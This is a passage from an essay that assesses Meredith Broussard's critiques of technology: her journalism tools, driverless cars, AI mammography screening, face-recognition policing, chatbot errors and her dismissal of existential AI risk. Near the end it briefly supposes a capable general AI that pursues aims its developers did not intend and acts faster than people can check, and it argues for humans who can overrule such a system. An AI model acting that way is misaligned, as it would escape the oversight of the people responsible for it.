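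Broussard's tools do well on that last point, because they give the reporter a clear role and real work to do. They also leave little room for errors of commission. Bailiwick did not label payments as suspicious, so Skift's writer had no verdict to accept, only figures, which the writer checked against the FEC filings. That check could catch a mistake in Bailiwick's processing, but not a false entry by a campaign, since Bailiwick's figures also came from the FEC. The story suggestion feature would have raised the risk, because a reporter on deadline might have assumed that the facts supported a suggested story.

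Errors of omission are the bigger worry. A chart directs attention to what its designer chose to include, and Broussard chose by asking leading reporters what they usually wrote about. A beginner who relied on Bailiwick would have learned to look where those reporters looked, and would probably have missed any kind of abuse that they had all missed. Because the display drew on 94.2 million records, the beginner could easily have assumed that nothing was missing.

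Lead Locator's designers had a similar problem when they tested the tool with journalists. By default, it showed only the top-ranked counties. Some users liked the short list, but others wanted to browse every county in a state, so the team added a button to show the full ranking.

Reporters without such tools have blind spots too. Columbia Journalism Review describes an automated news discovery project built to help Justin Rohrlich, a Daily Beast reporter who covers the federal courts, where there are far more filings than anyone could read. "There's no rhyme or reason why I would open one case or another," Rohrlich said of choosing cases without it. Software at least misses things consistently, so an editor who knows its rules can work out where to send someone to look.

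## From building tools to criticising AI claims, 2018 to 2026

Broussard concluded from Stacked Up that the remedy was to buy more books. In the introduction to *Artificial Unintelligence*, she asks why schools spend so much on classroom technology when a book in the hands of a child is cheap and works well. The evidence that textbooks raise scores is weaker than she implies, but her question shows where her criticism of the technology industry began. She had used software to compare the records, which it does well, without assuming that the solution would also be software.

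Broussard calls that assumption technochauvinism. In her thesis, she argues instead for using "the correct tool for the task", which is sometimes a computer and sometimes a book read on a parent's lap. In an interview for Marketplace's *What happens when AI is entrusted with medical decisions?* (2023), she gave the example of homelessness, where people need houses, not more code. Academics have adopted the word, and she counted 375 scholarly publications that use it.

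Her rule is hard to disagree with because hardly anyone sets out to use the wrong tool, but that also limits its usefulness. Applying it requires finding out how well each tool does the job, and the answer may change within a few years.

### Driverless cars

Broussard first rode in a self-driving car in 2007, and recalls that it almost killed her in a Boeing parking lot. By 2018 she accepted that the technology had improved a lot, but she wrote in *Artificial Unintelligence* that it still didn't work as well as a human brain, and that a self-driving school bus was guaranteed to crash.

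In March 2018 a self-driving Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. Broussard called the death inevitable in an article for The Atlantic, which Nextgov also ran as *Self-Driving Cars Still Don't Know How to See* (2018). She argued that the cars see poorly and can't react quickly, that image recognition makes mistakes and that GPS is vulnerable. She added that nobody needs a self-driving car to avoid traffic.

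The Uber had a safety driver behind the wheel to take over if necessary, so it was not a clean test of full autonomy. The death is at least as much a warning about asking a person to supervise a machine that usually works.

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in parts of the United States. Alphabet's Waymo had reached 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). The following month, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone with the app could hail a car in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, about 51,000 a day. Broussard's 2018 argument has not held up as a forecast of what driverless cars would be able to do.

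Her advice about edge cases has held up better. Waymo's remote staff helped its California cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about four times for every 100 rides. At least 96% of rides needed no help, which is far more autonomy than she expected, but Waymo still employs people to deal with the rest. The company also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months that summer. Because it chooses where they drive, a successful ride inside the service area doesn't show that the same car could drive anywhere.

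The California figures don't show whether the cars are safer than human drivers, because the state counts any contact, however minor, and people rarely report a scraped bumper. Waymo reported 201 collisions in the quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the state has published comparable figures.

Broussard's remark about traffic still has some merit, because 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California that quarter had no rider aboard. Ordinary taxis also spend time empty, so the figure doesn't show that robotaxis are worse, but it is relevant to a city choosing between robotaxis and more buses.

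### Reading mammograms

A routine mammogram in late 2019 led to Broussard's diagnosis of breast cancer. While reading her medical records, she found a note that both her doctor and an AI had read her scan. After she recovered, she ran her own mammograms through a different, open-source program and described the experiment in *More Than a Glitch* (2023).

She gives a detailed account in an episode of the Breastcancer.org podcast, *Bias in Healthcare AI* (2024). She had expected the program to study her whole medical record and tell her whether she had cancer. Instead, it looked at one or two still images, and the copies she had downloaded were too low in resolution. Better copies were available only on a CD sent by mail, and she had to buy a drive to read it. Once the program was working, it marked one area of the image and gave a score. As she explained in The Markup's *An AI Diagnosed Her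 with Breast Cancer* (2023), the score was a number between zero and one, not a percentage chance that the area was malignant.

The program had found Broussard's cancer. But her surgeon considered AI unnecessary in her case because the doctors already had a clear reading, according to MIT Technology Review's *Meet the AI expert who says we should stop using AI so much* (2023). One patient with a known cancer can't show how often a program misses cancers or raises false alarms, so the experiment is more useful for explaining what such a program does.

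Broussard told Marketplace that she was optimistic about AI assisting doctors but thought it unrealistic to expect it to replace them. A year later she was less optimistic about assistance too. She said on the podcast that she wouldn't pay the $40 some patients were being charged for an AI reading, and that breast cancer doctors had not found such software hugely useful since it appeared in the 1990s.

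A large Swedish trial has since found that AI helps radiologists catch a larger share of breast cancers at screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual system, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. They counted the cancers found at screening and those found afterwards, before the next screening or within two years. Radiologists caught 80.5% of these cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer.

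The software analyzed each mammogram first. It sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and highlighted suspicious areas for them, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). An interim analysis found that this reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

Broussard had described a different kind of assistance, in which doctors recorded their own opinion before seeing the program's result. In Sweden the program analysed each scan first, and its result determined how many doctors would read it. A radiologist still read every scan, and Gommers says the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI. But software can eliminate nearly half of the reading without replacing any particular doctor, so Broussard's distinction between assisting people and replacing them is less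 clear than it sounds.

The health benefit is also less certain than the increase in detection. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group (338 against 262), but only 11 fewer were found between screenings (82 against 93), and that smaller difference could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

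The researchers did not collect information on race or ethnicity, so the trial can't show whether medical AI works equally well for everyone, one of the main questions in *More Than a Glitch*. The trial does show that radiologists with this software can do better than radiologists without it. It doesn't show that they do better than the software alone, because no group had its scans read only by AI.

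The result may not apply to other kinds of medical work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. In both, the software flags something for a doctor to look at, much as Broussard's tools show figures to a reporter.

### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

The Swedish radiologists had a clear job and the training to do it, but in other settings, involving a person may achieve very little. In *More Than a Glitch*, Broussard tells the story of Robert Williams, a Detroit man whom police arrested after their face recognition system produced a false match. Officers must have accepted the match and acted on it, so having people in the loop did not prevent the wrongful arrest.

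Automation bias is one possible explanation, but an officer also needs an independent way to check a match. Looking at the two photographs again only repeats the comparison the software made. Finding out where the suspect was at the time of the crime is an independent check, as opening the box of calculus books at Palumbo was.

Broussard told MIT Technology Review that she does not support the use of face recognition in policing at all. Accuracy is part of the problem. Marketplace mentions a study by the researcher Joy Buolamwini in which programs that classify faces by gender were wrong about dark-skinned women more than a third of the time and about light-skinned men less than 1% of the time. Matching a suspect to a photograph is a different task, but the study showed that error rates can differ widely between groups.

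Broussard would object even to software that made no mistakes, because it would still add technology to Black, brown and poorer neighborhoods that are already overpoliced. She concedes that things would be different if communities had fully funded schools and social equity, and if everyone were an expert in both computer science and sociology, but in practice her position amounts to a ban.

Her research on gang databases gives another reason for caution. The sociologist Jeff Lane told her that people tend to leave gangs as they get older. Knowing how badly people maintain databases, she guessed that the police were not removing former members' names, and found that they were not required to. Philadelphia's textbook inventory also had outdated entries, but an outdated entry in a gang database could lead a police officer to treat someone who had left a gang as a member.

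For other systems, Broussard puts much of her hope in algorithmic auditing, the examination of algorithms for bias. She writes in her thesis that she plans to study audits of the systems used to evaluate patients for kidney transplants, and is working on standard criteria for reviewing algorithms in education. Cathy O'Neil, one of the auditors she admires, is more guarded. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and O'Neil (2026) discuss how an audit can create a false sense of security, and why the context in which people use an algorithm matters as well as its code. An audit of face recognition software, for example, could measure how often the software returns a false match, but not whether detectives in Detroit check a match before they make an arrest.

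### Generative AI and story ideas

Broussard's thesis, finished in April 2025, extends her criticism to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content from patterns in its training data. She contrasts generative AI with the Story Discovery Engine, which leaves the story idea to the reporter. Given 25 similar datasets, she argues, generative AI would write 25 almost identical stories, while a human reporter would probably find an interesting angle on each.

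She does not report having tried this. It is plausible if the software receives only the figures, because 25 schools with similar book shortages look much the same in the data. But the reporter's stories would differ largely because the reporter had visited the schools. In a fairer comparison, the software would also receive the reporter's notes.

She also objects that generative AI produces untruths. In spring 2024 her students worked with the investigative startup Proof News to test five major chatbots on questions about the US presidential election. The chatbots gave inaccurate information more than half the time. The work took 26 people a combined 320 hours, and companies have since replaced the tested models.

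On October 8, 2024, Broussard also tried Google's NotebookLM, a product aimed at writers that then ran on Gemini 1.5. She uploaded *Artificial Unintelligence* and asked for a summary of each chapter. In the book, she describes kindergarteners who count the pockets in their classroom every week and usually get the total slightly wrong. She calls them "kindergarten pocket data collectors". NotebookLM's summary incorrectly described the children as collecting pocket money.

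Her explanation is that a language model chooses a statistically likely next word, and "money" follows "pocket" far more often than "data" does. This is probably part of the answer, but her evidence is Google search trends, which are only a rough guide to the training data. The model also had the chapter to work from, so word frequency doesn't fully explain why it got the passage wrong.

The footnotes she clicked also led to unrelated passages, and the summaries were long and repetitive. One summary described Bailiwick as identifying anomalies and presenting them to reporters as possible leads, which conflicts with her own account of the tool, though she doesn't comment on the discrepancy.

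The test involved one book and one product, and Broussard both wrote the book and judged the result. It is good evidence that NotebookLM could misread a passage in October 2024, but poor evidence about what language models can do two years later. Summarizing a book is also a different task from finding a story.

Broussard's earlier claim that computers are too uncreative to originate story ideas is now hard to defend. Language models can prove new mathematical theorems, which requires more originality than noticing an odd expense in a campaign filing. In journalism, Rohrlich's court-filings project is meant to make some of the judgments she wanted to leave to reporters. These examples don't establish whether software chooses as well as an experienced reporter, which is harder to check than a mathematical proof.

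Broussard is still willing to experiment with automation that goes well beyond displaying a campaign's spending. In collaboration with the International Anti-Corruption Court, she is adapting her original paper on AI and investigative reporting to find out whether machine learning can detect or predict grand corruption in cross-border investigations.

### General AI and existential risk

In *Artificial Unintelligence*, Broussard describes general AI as the Hollywood version that people hope for and imagine. She writes that only narrow AI actually exists, and that it is purely mathematical. She says computer scientists gave up on general AI in the 1990s and that it is now called Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence.

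Both claims are wrong. DeepMind and OpenAI were founded after 2000 with general AI as their goal. Good Old-Fashioned AI usually means the older, rule-based approach, which includes expert systems and therefore Broussard's own Story Discovery Engine.

Her view of the danger of AI has not changed. In the thesis, she says she usually goes out of her way to explain that AI is "not an existential threat, merely another technology". When The Markup asked her in 2023 about a one-sentence letter in which 350 leaders in technology and AI warned of human extinction, she talked instead about harms people were already suffering. One of her examples was an algorithm in Rotterdam that was supposed to detect welfare fraud but, in her account, simply identified recent immigrants.

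She made the same argument in a February 2026 lecture. According to Skidmore College's *'It's not magic'* (2026), she called talk of existential risk a narrative that distracts from the real harm AI systems do to people. Two months later, she discussed technochauvinism and Hollywood's influence on ideas about AI in The Tech Humanist Show's *More Than A Glitch* (2026).

Broussard may be right that the more dramatic risk, that a future AI system endangers everyone, gets too much attention, but that doesn't affect whether the risk is real. People wrongly denied benefits in Rotterdam need help either way.

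Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies much of modern AI, both signed the 2023 letter. A general AI system could be dangerous without being a robot or sentient if it were highly capable, pursued aims its developers had not intended, and acted faster than people could check. Broussard's description of AI as mathematics that predicts the next word is accurate as far as it goes, but it sets no obvious limit on what a system can do by predicting words. In 2018 she could point to programs that each did one thing. A single language model can now write software, translate and prove theorems, so the difference between narrow and general AI has become a matter of degree. Researchers who expect general AI soon see no reason for progress to stop just short of human ability.

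That argument makes "imaginary" a poor description of general AI, which well-funded companies are trying to build and appear to be getting closer to. It doesn't establish when general AI will arrive or how dangerous it would be.

Only part of the case for assistive tools depends on this dispute. Broussard leaves some decisions to people because people are better at them, and general AI would remove that reason. It might also take over some of the checking, since a capable system could call a school and ask about its books. But someone would still need to be responsible, in a police department as much as in a newsroom. People who fear a powerful system with the wrong aims have a further reason to want humans who can overrule it, so some who signed the letter may want much the same safeguards as Broussard.
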